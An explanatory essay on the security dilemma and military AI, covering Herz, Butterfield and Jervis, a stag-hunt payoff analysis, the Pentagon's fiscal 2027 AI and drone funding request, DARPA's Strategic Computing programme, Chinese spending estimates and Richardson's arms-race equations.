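# Military AI and the security dilemma: state funding, secrecy and the prospects for arms control

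## What the security dilemma is

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. These steps may be new weapons, forces on higher alert or new alliances. *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022), an essay from the Quincy Institute, an American foreign-policy think tank, describes the result as a tightening spiral of hostility that leaves neither side better off. Scholars developed the idea for armies, fleets and nuclear missiles. The same worry now extends to artificial intelligence (AI): one state funds military AI to be safer, and its rivals see the spending as a threat and fund their own.

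Military AI is AI built or adapted for armed forces, from logistics software to targeting, cyber operations and autonomous weapons. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and private companies build most of them. Both need compute, the processing power that specialised chips in data centres supply to train and run AI models. Much of AI is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that finds flaws in a company's own software can also find them in a foreign ministry's.

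### Anarchy and the vicious circle

Theories of the security dilemma start from anarchy, which in international relations means the absence of an authority above states that can make and enforce laws, rather than chaos. A state that suffers an attack or a broken promise therefore has no police to call.

The German scholar John Herz named the problem in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He reasoned that groups living side by side under anarchy must worry about being attacked, subjected or annihilated, so they acquire more power to escape the power of others. That makes the others less secure, and they prepare for the worst. Since no group in such a world can ever feel entirely secure, the process has no natural end, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on". This can happen even if no group wants conquest. Herz had the nuclear stand-off of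 his day in mind, but he thought the dilemma was as old as human society.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield came to a similar view at the same time. In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he observed that people at war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, historians often find that both sides were partly right, though one was too wilful and the other too proud, and that a "terrible predicament" had set them at cross-purposes. Butterfield thought ordinary greed and obstinacy were enough to make some situations unmanageable.

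Herz and Butterfield disagreed about what causes the security dilemma and whether it can be overcome. Herz traced it to anarchy, Butterfield to fear and to a sinfulness that all people share. According to the article *To put oneself into the other fellow's place*, Butterfield held in a 1951 book that leaders had no prospect of overcoming the mutual suspicion he called "Hobbesian fear". Herz thought that adversaries could come to understand each other. The disagreement matters because any attempt by one government to reassure another assumes that Herz was right.

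### When attack is easier and weapons look alike

All states live under anarchy, with no government above them, yet some neighbours arm against each other and others hardly do. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), tries to explain the difference. Jervis pointed out that a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. States can seldom protect themselves so harmlessly, even when their intentions are good. A government that wants only to keep what it has cannot bind its successors, and its neighbours know this.

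He argues that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether forces suited to defending look different from forces suited to attacking.

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. The balance between attack and defence affects peacetime spending. If fifty cents of defence offsets a dollar of a rival's attacking forces, each side can respond to the other's spending with a smaller increase, and the increases shrink until they stop. If offsetting that dollar takes a dollar fifty, each response is larger than the last and the two sides enter an arms race, in which each drives the other to expand its military power rapidly. The balance also matters in a crisis, because when striking first gives an advantage, a government has a reason to start a war merely because it fears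 one.

Jervis's example is Europe before 1914. Bismarck's wars had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and statesmen expected future wars to be similar. They recruited allies in advance and reacted sharply to increases in each other's defence budgets. Both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an insurmountable lead. Germany saw no way to simply hold its position.

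The war then showed that governments had been wrong to think the technology favoured attackers, as trenches and machine guns gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Had governments known this, they would have rushed their armies to their own trenches, which threatened no one. At sea, by contrast, everyone knew the danger that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications posed to an attacking fleet, and when war came each navy prepared to defend itself. Governments acted on their beliefs about whether attack or defence had the advantage, even when those beliefs were wrong.

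The buildup of those same navies before the war also shows what happens when defensive and offensive forces look alike. Britain lived on trade and needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also stop German trade and cut off German colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas a British victory at sea could bring Britain no nearer to Berlin. Jervis judges Grey half correct. The German navy really was an instrument against Britain, but the British overlooked how their own fleet looked to Germany. Counting ships could not have shown whether a fleet was meant for defense or attack, since the same ships could do both.

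Some military preparations are recognisably defensive. Fortifications cannot advance into another country, and Russia built its railways to a broader gauge than its neighbours used, which hampered any army crossing the border, including its own. A state that relies on such measures shows that it is not preparing to attack, and its neighbours get a warning if it later starts buying something else. Jervis combined the two conditions into four situations.

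| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Worst case: arms races are likely and crises tempt states to strike first. Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it, comes close. | The dilemma exists, but cautious states can find policies that suit both. Most of history comes closest to this. |
| **Forces look different** | No dilemma, though conquest is possible. States can watch for warning signs. | Safest case: a state can protect itself without alarming anyone. |

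He thought the safest case was within reach in the first decade of the twentieth century, if decision makers had understood their weapons. He also saw it in a nuclear world where each superpower relied on missile submarines that the other could not find. These submarines could punish an attack but could not destroy each other, so one side could build more without the other needing to respond.

Both conditions have their critics. At the disarmament conferences between the world wars, the Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga argued that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on which end of it you are facing. The British foreign secretary John Simon replied that many cases are clear even if the line is blurred. Jervis sides with Simon but concedes a good deal. He notes that anti-aircraft missiles seem purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.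 More recently, scholars who call themselves offensive realists have argued that the balance between attack and defence is too vague to explain much, and that states will take any advantage they can get. History partly supports them, since statesmen misread the balance before both world wars, and Jervis himself could not say which side it favoured for the conventional weapons of the 1970s. The balance is therefore a poor tool for prediction, but this does much less to weaken the claim that governments will arm faster and act sooner if they believe attack has the advantage.

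### Frightened rivals and greedy ones

In the cases described so far, both rivals would have been content to keep what they had. Sometimes one of them wants more, and then most of the advice is reversed.

Jervis set out two models in a 1976 book. In the spiral model, both sides act out of fear. Each responds to the other's defensive moves as if they were hostile, which produces a spiral of build-ups. In the deterrence model, one side is expansionist and restraint by the other invites attack. According to course notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, both models explain war by a government's false expectation that its policy will make the other side comply. In the spiral model, the government threatens a rival that is only afraid, and the rival arms instead of backing down. In the deterrence model, the government tries to satisfy a rival with concessions, but the rival wants more and presses on.

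Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, divides rivals into greedy states and insecure ones, which call for opposite responses. The standard advice is to deter a greedy state by strengthening one's military advantages and making one's resolve plain. Doing the same to an insecure state gives it more to fear. Reassurance might calm an insecure state, but it gives a greedy state an opportunity to exploit.

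Both kinds of rival build weapons, and a government that is sure of its own innocence tends to misread a rival's motives for doing so. According to Jervis, the government knows that its own arms are defensive, assumes that the rival knows this too, and concludes that a rival which objects or arms in reply must be planning aggression. He found this reasoning in a 1949 Senate hearing on the treaty that founded NATO. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed.

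People who know about spirals can make the reverse mistake of treating an aggressor as a frightened state. In the 1930s the British were inclined to see Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a frightened Germany, but in Jervis's words it "helped destroy Europe". Governments have no formula for knowing in advance which of the two mistakes they are about to make.

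Spirals can also occur without misperception. Another set of notes on MIT OpenCourseWare reserves the term "spiral model" for conflicts that feed on misperception, and treats separately the tragic spirals that arise from security competition itself. Better information about a rival's motives might end the first kind, but two states that understand each other perfectly can still be stuck in the second if the only weapons that protect them also threaten each other.

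### How much trust restraint needs

A government that cannot tell which kind of rival it faces has to guess, and a simple game shows how confident it needs to be to act on that guess. Two states each choose whether to arm or to show restraint, without knowing what the other has chosen. Each number is the value of an outcome to the state that is choosing.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
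| **State restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State arms** | 3 | 2 |

Mutual restraint is the best result for both sides, and being the only one unarmed is the worst. This is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers restraint if it is confident enough that the other will show it too. It is also called the stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's that Jervis retells. Hunters who work together can trap a stag and all eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

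Let *p* be the chance that the rival shows restraint. A state that shows restraint can expect 4*p*, because it gets 4 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. A state that arms can expect 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* exceeds 2/3. The odds of the rival's restraint must be better than two to one because, compared with arming, restraint gains one point if the rival shows restraint and loses two if the rival arms.

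That standard is demanding, given that both states have the same favourite outcome. Suppose each thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other is greedy and will arm whatever happens. Then *p* is at most 60 per cent, which is too low to meet the standard, so both arm even if neither is greedy. Each then sees the other arming, as a greedy state would, and becomes more suspicious. Voicing the suspicion does not help, because, as Jervis notes, a hunter who says he doubts his companions gives them a reason to doubt him.

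The threshold depends on the payoffs. Jervis lists the changes that favour cooperation: larger gains from mutual restraint, a smaller gain from arming alone, a worse outcome when both arm, and a less harmful outcome for a state that shows restraint while its rival arms. In this example, a one-point change of any of these kinds lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. He put most weight on the last, since a state that can survive a rival's cheating can wait and see. American officials disagreed about how bad that outcome, scored as zero in the table, would really be when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough that a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first.

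If the value of being the only side armed rises from 3 to 5, arming alone becomes better than mutual restraint. A state that arms then gets 5 instead of 4 if its rival shows restraint, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival arms, so arming is the better choice for every value of *p*. This one change turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint (4 each) to the outcome they get (2 each).

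Governments do rank outcomes in this way, but they sometimes leave some out. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to extend a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive one. If both built, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The army recommended building, but its memorandum left out the possibility that neither side would build, and without that possibility building was bound to look like the better choice.

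Evidence of a rival's restraint therefore has a different effect in each game. In the trust dilemma, convincing evidence can be enough to persuade a state to hold back too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it has no effect, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint still prefers 5 to 4. But if the same two states expect to meet again indefinitely, Jervis argues, each would willingly give up its power to arm provided the other did too.

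## How military money reaches AI, and how much it speeds it up

The games in the last section rest on the assumption that a state gains something by arming. For AI, whether it does depends on what military money buys. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was rising four- to fivefold a year. Military investment is often said to drive exponential growth in AI, meaning growth by the same factor every year, but private companies paid for most of it. The questions to test are how much governments add, and whether their money raises the yearly growth factor or only adds to one year's total.

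### From grants to guaranteed demand

Research grants are the oldest route. In the mid-1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for long-range research, spent only about a tenth of its budget on computer science, yet it was the field's largest single funder in the United States. In *Computer technology*, a 2003 review for *Issues in Science and Technology*, John Alic credits defence spending with fostering the research community that became computer science, as well as the new occupations of programmer and systems analyst. Grants help most when an idea has no product and nobody else will fund it.

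The Pentagon gave this route low priority in its plans for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. The trade publication MeriTalk reported a request of $25.7 billion for science and technology, focused on hypersonic defence, batteries and nuclear energy. The Army's part would fall from about $4 billion to $2.9 billion.

Procurement, the buying of finished systems, pays for progress only indirectly, through the supplier's revenue. It can matter a great deal when the armed forces are the main customer, but for AI they are now one customer among many. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* (2026), the Pentagon is hurrying to fit commercial AI models into battle management, threat detection and supply logistics. Companies built those models for civilian buyers and would have built them without military orders. Those orders probably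 do more to advance products that civilians do not want, such as software that lets a group of armed drones work together.

A government can also buy the chips and data centres itself. This is the most direct route to frontier AI, since the companies are spending most on compute. The "AI Arsenal" plan that DefenseScoop described would cost $29.5 billion and pay for data centres secure enough for classified work and a first fleet of AI supercomputers. Such a purchase may push the frontier forward if the government uses the chips to train new models, but not if it only uses them to run existing models on intelligence reports.

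With loans, the amount in the budget is much smaller than the amount lent, because American budgets count only what the government expects to lose, called the credit subsidy. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to manufacturers of critical technology, wants $20 billion in subsidy to draw on $200 billion of lending authority that Congress granted in 2025. The office's funding for the previous year was $1.5 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Nobody has said what share of the new loans would go to anything connected with AI, and a loan that a bank would have made anyway adds no funding.

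Finally, a government can promise to buy a product, so that a company can build a factory before the orders arrive. The Pentagon wants $23.6 billion for loans, purchase commitments and similar agreements under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it support domestic industry. The money would cover microelectronics as well as missiles, castings and batteries.

Companies have to believe a promise of this kind, and the Pentagon's own budget makes that harder. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects that the administration has moved long-term purchases out of the annual budget and into one-time money. The committee says this weakens the stable signals that persuade companies to invest in research and production. Its example is a request for $43.4 billion in one-time money to start multi-year munitions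 contracts, which it calls "at best, a contradiction in terms".

### Strategic Computing, 1983–93

The United States has tried once before to speed up AI with a large military programme. In 1982 the trade ministry of Japan, an American ally, launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year civilian effort to build computers that ran many processors at once and reasoned by logic. American officials saw it as a challenge to their technological lead, much as they had seen the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Partly in response, DARPA began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983. Britain set up a programme of its own in 1984.

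Rivalry with Japan was only part of the reason for DARPA's Strategic Computing programme. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, the standard history, call the DARPA manager Robert Kahn the programme's godfather and say he conceived it as a source of patronage for his "professional family", the computer researchers. Funders of military research may cite a foreign threat when paying for work they wanted to support anyway.

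DARPA planned to improve chips, processing speed, computer architecture and AI software together, according to War on the Rocks, a publication on military affairs. Better chips would make faster machines, which would run more capable software. The work would produce an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and a robotic vehicle for the Army. The plan was weak because every layer depended on the one beneath it, and nobody yet knew how to give software the enormous stock of common sense it turned out to need.

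DARPA spent about $1 billion over ten years. The programme's goals changed repeatedly, and its managers tried at least eight ways of organising it. After about 1990 it was absorbed into a broader federal initiative for supercomputers and networks, which aimed at numerical computing rather than machine intelligence. Its best-known product was a line of massively parallel computers made by Thinking Machines. According to Alic, 90 per cent of them went to federal agencies or defence contractors, and the company went bankrupt. He could find few civilian spin-offs a decade after the programme ended.

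Bureaucratic boundaries also influenced some of the research. The Pentagon had given another programme a near-monopoly on research into silicon chips. Most observers thought this was why DARPA funded chips made of gallium arsenide, a rival material that would then have to outperform silicon. A company would have chosen whichever material looked more promising.

War on the Rocks writes of the programme's "eventual collapse", but Alic thinks it misleading to call it a failure, because its aims were too mixed for any simple measure and military systems took 15 or 20 years to reach the field. Most of the programme's veterans believed it had made a historic contribution to computing, although Roland and Shiman found that they disagreed about its goals and achievements. *ARPA and SCI*, a later review of the same history, suggests that many of its aims were premature. This view has some merit, because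 massively parallel hardware did become the basis of modern AI, but roughly two decades after the programme ended and on chips that companies had first developed for video games.

The historians do not compare the $1 billion with what DARPA and other agencies were spending on similar work before and after, so it is hard to tell how much of the research was new and how much would have gone ahead under another program. Alic considers this comparison perhaps the first thing anyone interested in policy would ask about.

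DARPA had much greater success sponsoring the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. In another review of the book, *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen points out that while Strategic Computing spent huge sums on AI, Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with virtually no financial support. He wonders what might have happened if the programme had backed networking instead. The ARPANET and its successors grew slowly for three decades before most people had heard of them.

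Defence money can help build a whole field if it arrives early and funders can wait for results. Strategic Computing was meant to produce particular results within ten years, and it mostly did not.

### The fiscal 2027 request

The sums now under discussion are much larger. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War (the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense) requests $350 billion on top of $1.1 trillion in ordinary funding. Of the $350 billion, $102.5 billion comes under "next generation technology and autonomy".

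| Item | Request | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and autonomy | $53.6 billion | Drones, defences against them, logistics, training and control software |
| AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | Data centres and chips, from regional centres to containers that move with the troops |
| AI-enabled deterrence | $2.4 billion | "Disruptive capabilities"; the details are classified |
| Pace-setting projects | $0.5 billion | AI for cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance |

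Most of the drone money would not go directly to AI. The largest part, $16.9 billion, would buy unmanned systems for air, land and sea. Another $14.4 billion would go to defences against enemy drones at more than 250 sites, $13.5 billion to logistics and $4.3 billion to operators and their training. The line closest to AI research, at about 8 per cent of the total, is $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software that lets unmanned systems work together.

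Even so, funding for the office in charge of the drone plan would rise from $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 to $54.6 billion, including $1 billion from the ordinary budget. This is apparently the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

Most of the $46 billion may go to government-owned AI infrastructure, which is how the whole sum is usually described, but the Department of War also lists investment in facilities that contractors would own and run. The department's regional centres would support both a "strategic training core" and everyday operations alongside military commands. It does not say how much would go to training. MeriTalk calls the project a multi-year effort, so the amount requested in one year's budget is not the amount that would be spent that year.

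All four items in the table are mandatory spending, which here means one-time money outside the annual defence bill. The Pentagon will get it only if Congress passes a separate reconciliation bill, a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told Breaking Defense that the department chose this route partly because it allowed more flexibility about when to spend, which suits technology that changes quickly.

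By early December 2026 the gamble seemed nearly lost. In July, House Republicans had proposed a framework with $60 billion for defence instead of $350 billion, and the House adopted the budget resolution for it by two votes. *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the November elections, which gave Democrats control of Congress from January. *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* (Santaliz, 2026), published by Axios on 19 November, reported that House Republicans thought the Senate's $350 billion plan could not pass the House without matching spending cuts. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, would only call its passage an "open question", according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass massive defense bill*.

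Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'* reported that Trump insisted on 2 December that his defence request could not be cut, and that reconciliation appeared to have hit a dead end. Senators were by then negotiating a stopgap bill to keep the government open after 11 December. Jewish Insider's *Congressional Republicans receptive to a deal with Dems to limit scope of Iran war* (2026) reported that the bill might include a still undecided amount of extra defence money to replace munitions and other supplies.

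Some of the request may survive in another form. The Senate Appropriations Committee's annual defence bill, summarised in *Defense, 2027*, would move nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into ordinary funding. The drone office would get an additional $3 billion, a small fraction of what the Pentagon wanted. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* lists missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions as priorities the committee would fund this way, but does not mention AI infrastructure. The $46 billion is therefore best read as what the Pentagon wants.

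### What China spends

Even the total of China's military spending is disputed. The official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $245 billion). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which tracks military spending worldwide, estimated the true figure at $336 billion, according to International Business Times UK's *Marjorie Taylor Greene Pushes Back on Trump's $1.5 Trillion Military Budget* (2026). The institute counts items that the official budget leaves out, such as paramilitary police and some military research. In his appeal of 2 December, Trump claimed that China was spending over $4 trillion, including subsidies. That is hard to believe, since it is nearly twelve times the institute's estimate and about a fifth of the Chinese economy.

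None of these figures separates AI from other military spending. The best-known attempt to do so is *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They searched tens of thousands of purchase records that the Chinese army and state-owned defence companies published in 2020, found 343 contracts for AI equipment, and estimated that the army was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Their method could not capture classified contracts, and the records are now six years old, so the true figure could be several times higher today.

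China also has government guidance funds, which are state-backed and take stakes in companies the government wants to encourage. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, 2024) traced on the order of $200 billion from such funds into AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $10 billion a year. But the definition of an AI-related firm is broad, and most of these firms make civilian products. Adding this sum to the army's purchases would not measure spending on military AI or on Chinese AI as a whole.

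Anyone who says that China outspends the United States on military AI, or the reverse, is therefore mostly guessing.

### Why $46 billion buys about two weeks

Private spending is better documented. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI data centres (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is more than twice the estimate for China's total military spending and nearly 16 times the Pentagon's request for AI infrastructure. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have since raised their plans.

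A rough calculation turns the comparison into time. Suppose that the Pentagon spends the whole $46 billion in one year, that all of it becomes compute for training frontier models, and that it goes as far as private money does. Since 46 is 6.3 per cent of 725, total compute rises by 6.3 per cent. If compute grows fivefold a year, the time it would have taken to grow by that much anyway is

ln(1.063) ÷ ln(5) ≈ 0.038 years, or about 14 days.

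So the spending would bring the trend forward by about two weeks. For example, companies could train a model on 1 June that they otherwise couldn't have trained until 15 June.

Each assumption could be wrong, and not always in the same direction. The figures below change one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Trend comes forward by |
|---|---|
| All $46 billion adds to private spending in one year | 14 days |
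| The Pentagon spreads the money evenly over four years | Under 4 days in the first year |
| Half the money replaces private spending | 7 days |
| Compute grows threefold a year, not fivefold | 20 days |
| Every public dollar draws in a private one | 27 days |
| The whole $102.5 billion, drones included, becomes training compute | 30 days |
| All $46 billion goes to one developer that is already spending $200 billion | 47 days |

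An addition of compute has a larger effect when growth is slower, because it then equals more months of growth. The total stock of compute probably grows less than fivefold a year, since that rate describes the compute in the largest training runs. The four firms' spending was set to rise by only 77 per cent in 2026, and the rest of the growth in those runs comes from better chips, longer runs and a greater concentration of chips on single projects.

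The last row matters more because the largest single project sets the frontier, rather than the industry's total. A government that gave all its funding to one developer could therefore get much more for its money. The Pentagon has not proposed this, and its plan divides the money between training, daily operations and equipment for troops in the field.

Spending is also likely to be delayed. Congress gave the Pentagon roughly $150 billion through reconciliation in 2025, and the Senate Appropriations Committee found that almost a year later the department had committed only half of it.

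A small one-off boost to an exponential process does not change its growth rate, so the lead in time stays fixed even as the absolute gap grows. For example, a quantity that starts at 1 and grows fivefold a year reaches 5, then 25, then 125. With a one-off addition of 6.3 per cent, it starts at 1.063 and reaches about 5.3, then 26.6, then 133. It stays 6.3 per cent ahead, which is equal to two weeks' growth.

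If the yearly factor instead rises from 5 to 6, the quantity reaches 6, 36 and 216 over three years. By then it is 73 per cent, or about four months, ahead of the original curve, and the lead is still growing. Military money would drive exponential growth in any strong sense only if it raised the yearly factor like this and kept it raised.

Even the estimate of a lasting two-week lead is high, because it assumes that later growth builds on the larger base. If companies instead buy only what they would have bought anyway, the number of Pentagon chips stays the same while the rest of the industry grows fivefold in a year, which would cut the lead to less than three days.

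### How the effect could be larger

Comparing budgets leaves out how military spending affects what other people do. The best evidence on this comes from *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (first circulated in 2019), in which Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen tested whether government-funded research replaces private research or encourages it. Governments may direct money to industries that are already growing, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so they used changes in defence research budgets, which tend to follow wars and foreign tensions more than the prospects of any one industry. In data from industries across rich countries and from French firms, a 10 per cent rise in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by about 5 per cent.

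This is good evidence that defence spending draws in other money, but the estimate does not fully carry over to AI. It concerns research contracts, whereas most of the fiscal 2027 money would buy hardware. It also describes moderate changes in industries where the government was already a substantial funder, so it doesn't apply to a drone office whose budget is meant to grow 240-fold in one year. Even if each dollar of the $46 billion did draw in another, the trend would come forward by only 27 days, as the table shows.

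Early funding is more likely to have a large effect. A small grant to a neglected idea can matter more than billions spent on a popular one, as happened with the ARPANET. A tally of one year's spending would have missed that effect. But few ideas in AI are now as short of money as networking once was, and the Army plans to cut its early-stage research. There may still be a neglected approach that a grant could advance, though the effect would probably take many years to show.

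Assured demand could raise the growth rate itself. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and their owners worry that demand will fall before they have recovered the cost. A military customer that promised to buy throughout that period could persuade them to build more. But Hurst told Breaking Defense that the items in the reconciliation request were largely one-time increases, so a supplier deciding whether to build a factory that will run for 20 years has little reason to count on them.

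Governments can also speed up AI by relaxing rules, which costs them almost nothing and so doesn't appear in budget comparisons. When the Pentagon explained its plan for AI supercomputers to DefenseScoop, it cited the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, which seeks to limit federal and state regulation of AI and build infrastructure faster. If power connections and permits are the main constraint on companies, faster approval could speed up AI more than $46 billion in chips would. It is unclear how much of this deregulation to attribute to the military, since governments also want data centres for economic reasons, but fear of a rival makes exemptions easier to argue for.

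The remaining argument, that an early gain should compound because better models help to build better models, is partly right. Suppose that the speed of progress depends only on how advanced AI already is. If a one-off push takes AI to a point it would otherwise have reached two weeks later, AI then follows the same path as before, two weeks early. The lead stays at two weeks however fast progress becomes, but AI improves more in two weeks when progress is faster. When progress is slow, two weeks may mean a slightly better model. If AI were ever improving many times faster than it is now, two weeks might separate one generation of systems from the next.

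That could matter a good deal to two rivals, since each cares about its position relative to the other, but it does not mean that military money is the cause of the growth.

### Competition for chips and people

The calculation so far has assumed that the Pentagon's purchases add to the total number of chips, but in the short run they may not. Manufacturers can make only so many advanced chips in a year, and if they are already selling all of them, a new buyer with $46 billion mostly gets its chips by outbidding other buyers. Companies then get fewer chips or pay more for each.

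In the extreme case, the Pentagon uses every chip it buys for logistics, and a company would otherwise have used each one to train a frontier model. By the same arithmetic, the spending then delays the frontier by about two weeks. The true effect presumably lies between the extremes, depending on how close chip factories are to full capacity and what the military does with its machines. A government could strengthen its own forces while slowing AI progress overall.

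Skilled people are scarce as well. Austan Goolsbee's *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998) found that a large part of an increase in American government research spending went into higher salaries. Companies without government contracts had to pay the higher salaries too, so some of them could afford less research. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen checked for this and found that research employment had also risen, so in their data the extra money did more than raise salaries. But they studied whole industries, whereas few people can lead the training of a frontier model, and a classified project may have to exclude many of them because they are not citizens.

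Manufacturers eventually build more factories and universities train more researchers, so crowding out is worst in the year the money arrives, while most of the benefits come later. A steady programme could outlast the shortage it caused, but a surge of one or two years, which the Pentagon has requested, might end before the new factories opened.

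## How one state's build-up prompts another's

A build-up can alarm a rival even when it does little to advance the technology. The Pentagon's $46 billion might bring frontier AI forward by two weeks or not at all, but Chinese planners have to prepare for what they think it will buy. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and pacifist, described this kind of reaction with a pair of equations. The equations are crude, but they show why only some build-ups level off.

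### Richardson's model

Let *x* and *y* be the amounts that two rival states spend on arms each year. Richardson's equations give the rate at which each amount changes:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The coefficient *k* measures how strongly the first state reacts to its rival's arms. Fatigue, *a*, is the restraint from cost and weariness, which grows with the state's own spending. Grievance, *g*, is whatever would make the state arm even against an unarmed rival, such as a territorial claim. The corresponding terms for the second state are *l*, *b* and *h*.

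Spending stops changing when both rates are zero, which happens at

x = (bg + kh) ÷ (ab − kl) and y = (ah + lg) ÷ (ab − kl).

The two states settle at these levels only if ab > kl, meaning that the product of their fatigue coefficients is greater than the product of their reaction coefficients. Suppose that a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, with amounts in billions of dollars, and that both states start from zero.

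| Reaction (k = l) | Each settles at | After 2 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 18 | 63 | 95 |
| 1.1 | No limit | 22 | 172 | 1,909 |

With a reaction of 0.5, a state eventually adds fifty cents for every dollar its rival adds, as in Jervis's example of cheap defence. At 0.9, spending still levels off, but at five times the level reached at 0.5, and at 1.1 it never levels off. An observer could hardly tell the last two cases apart in the early years, since after two years each state is spending 18 at 0.9 and 22 at 1.1.

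Because the condition depends on the product of the two reactions, one calm state can be enough to stop a spiral. If k is 1.5 and l is only 0.5, their product is 0.75 and spending settles at 100 for the nervous state and 60 for the calm one. A state with no grievance may still end up armed, purely because its neighbour is armed. If g is 10, h is zero and both reactions are 0.5, the first state settles at about 13 and the second at about 7.

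The states in the model react to each other's current spending and do not look ahead, whereas a real government may arm early because it expects a threat, or hold back because it hopes for an agreement. The model also treats arms as a single quantity, so it cannot represent a breakthrough that makes a rival's weapons obsolete, or a state weakening its rival by refusing to sell it parts.

It also assumes each state knows exactly what the other has. Suppose both react at 0.9 but overestimate each other by a quarter. Each then reacts to a real dollar as if it were $1.25, so the effective reaction rises to 1.125 and a race that would have levelled off at 100 grows without limit.

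Finally, the Richardson model assumes that states react immediately. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to a more elaborate version. Beyond the threshold of stability, possible outcomes include a "chronic arms race", which is a cycle of build-up, exhaustion, détente and new fear, and what the paper calls a "powder keg". Delays in AI vary widely, since a chip factory takes years to build and a software update may take days.

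### Jervis's two conditions applied to AI

Jervis thought the security dilemma was at its worst when attack had the advantage and forces for attack and defence looked alike. Attack and defence are harder to tell apart with AI than with most earlier weapons. Even with full access to a bug-finding model, an inspector could not tell whether the owner meant to repair their own networks or break into someone else's.

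Grey could count German ships, but a rival's military AI is harder to assess. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, told Luisa Rodriguez in an October 2025 interview that governments can compare numbers of aircraft and tanks and decide not to fight. But they have no good way, he said, to tell whose software for coordinating a drone swarm is better without fighting a battle. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that even the people who test AI systems measure their abilities imprecisely and often get them wrong. Chips and data centres are easier to count, but the count indicates how much computing a state could do without revealing how the state uses it.

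It is much less clear whether AI gives attackers the advantage, and the battlefield evidence so far does not show that it generally does. Ukraine used explosive drone boats costing a few tens of millions of dollars to sink or damage several Russian warships worth hundreds of millions. On land, however, Scharre thinks drones have helped to freeze the front line, because neither army can gather troops for an assault without the other seeing them from the air. He also expects better surveillance to make surprise attacks harder, and notes that American intelligence saw Russia preparing its 2022 invasion.

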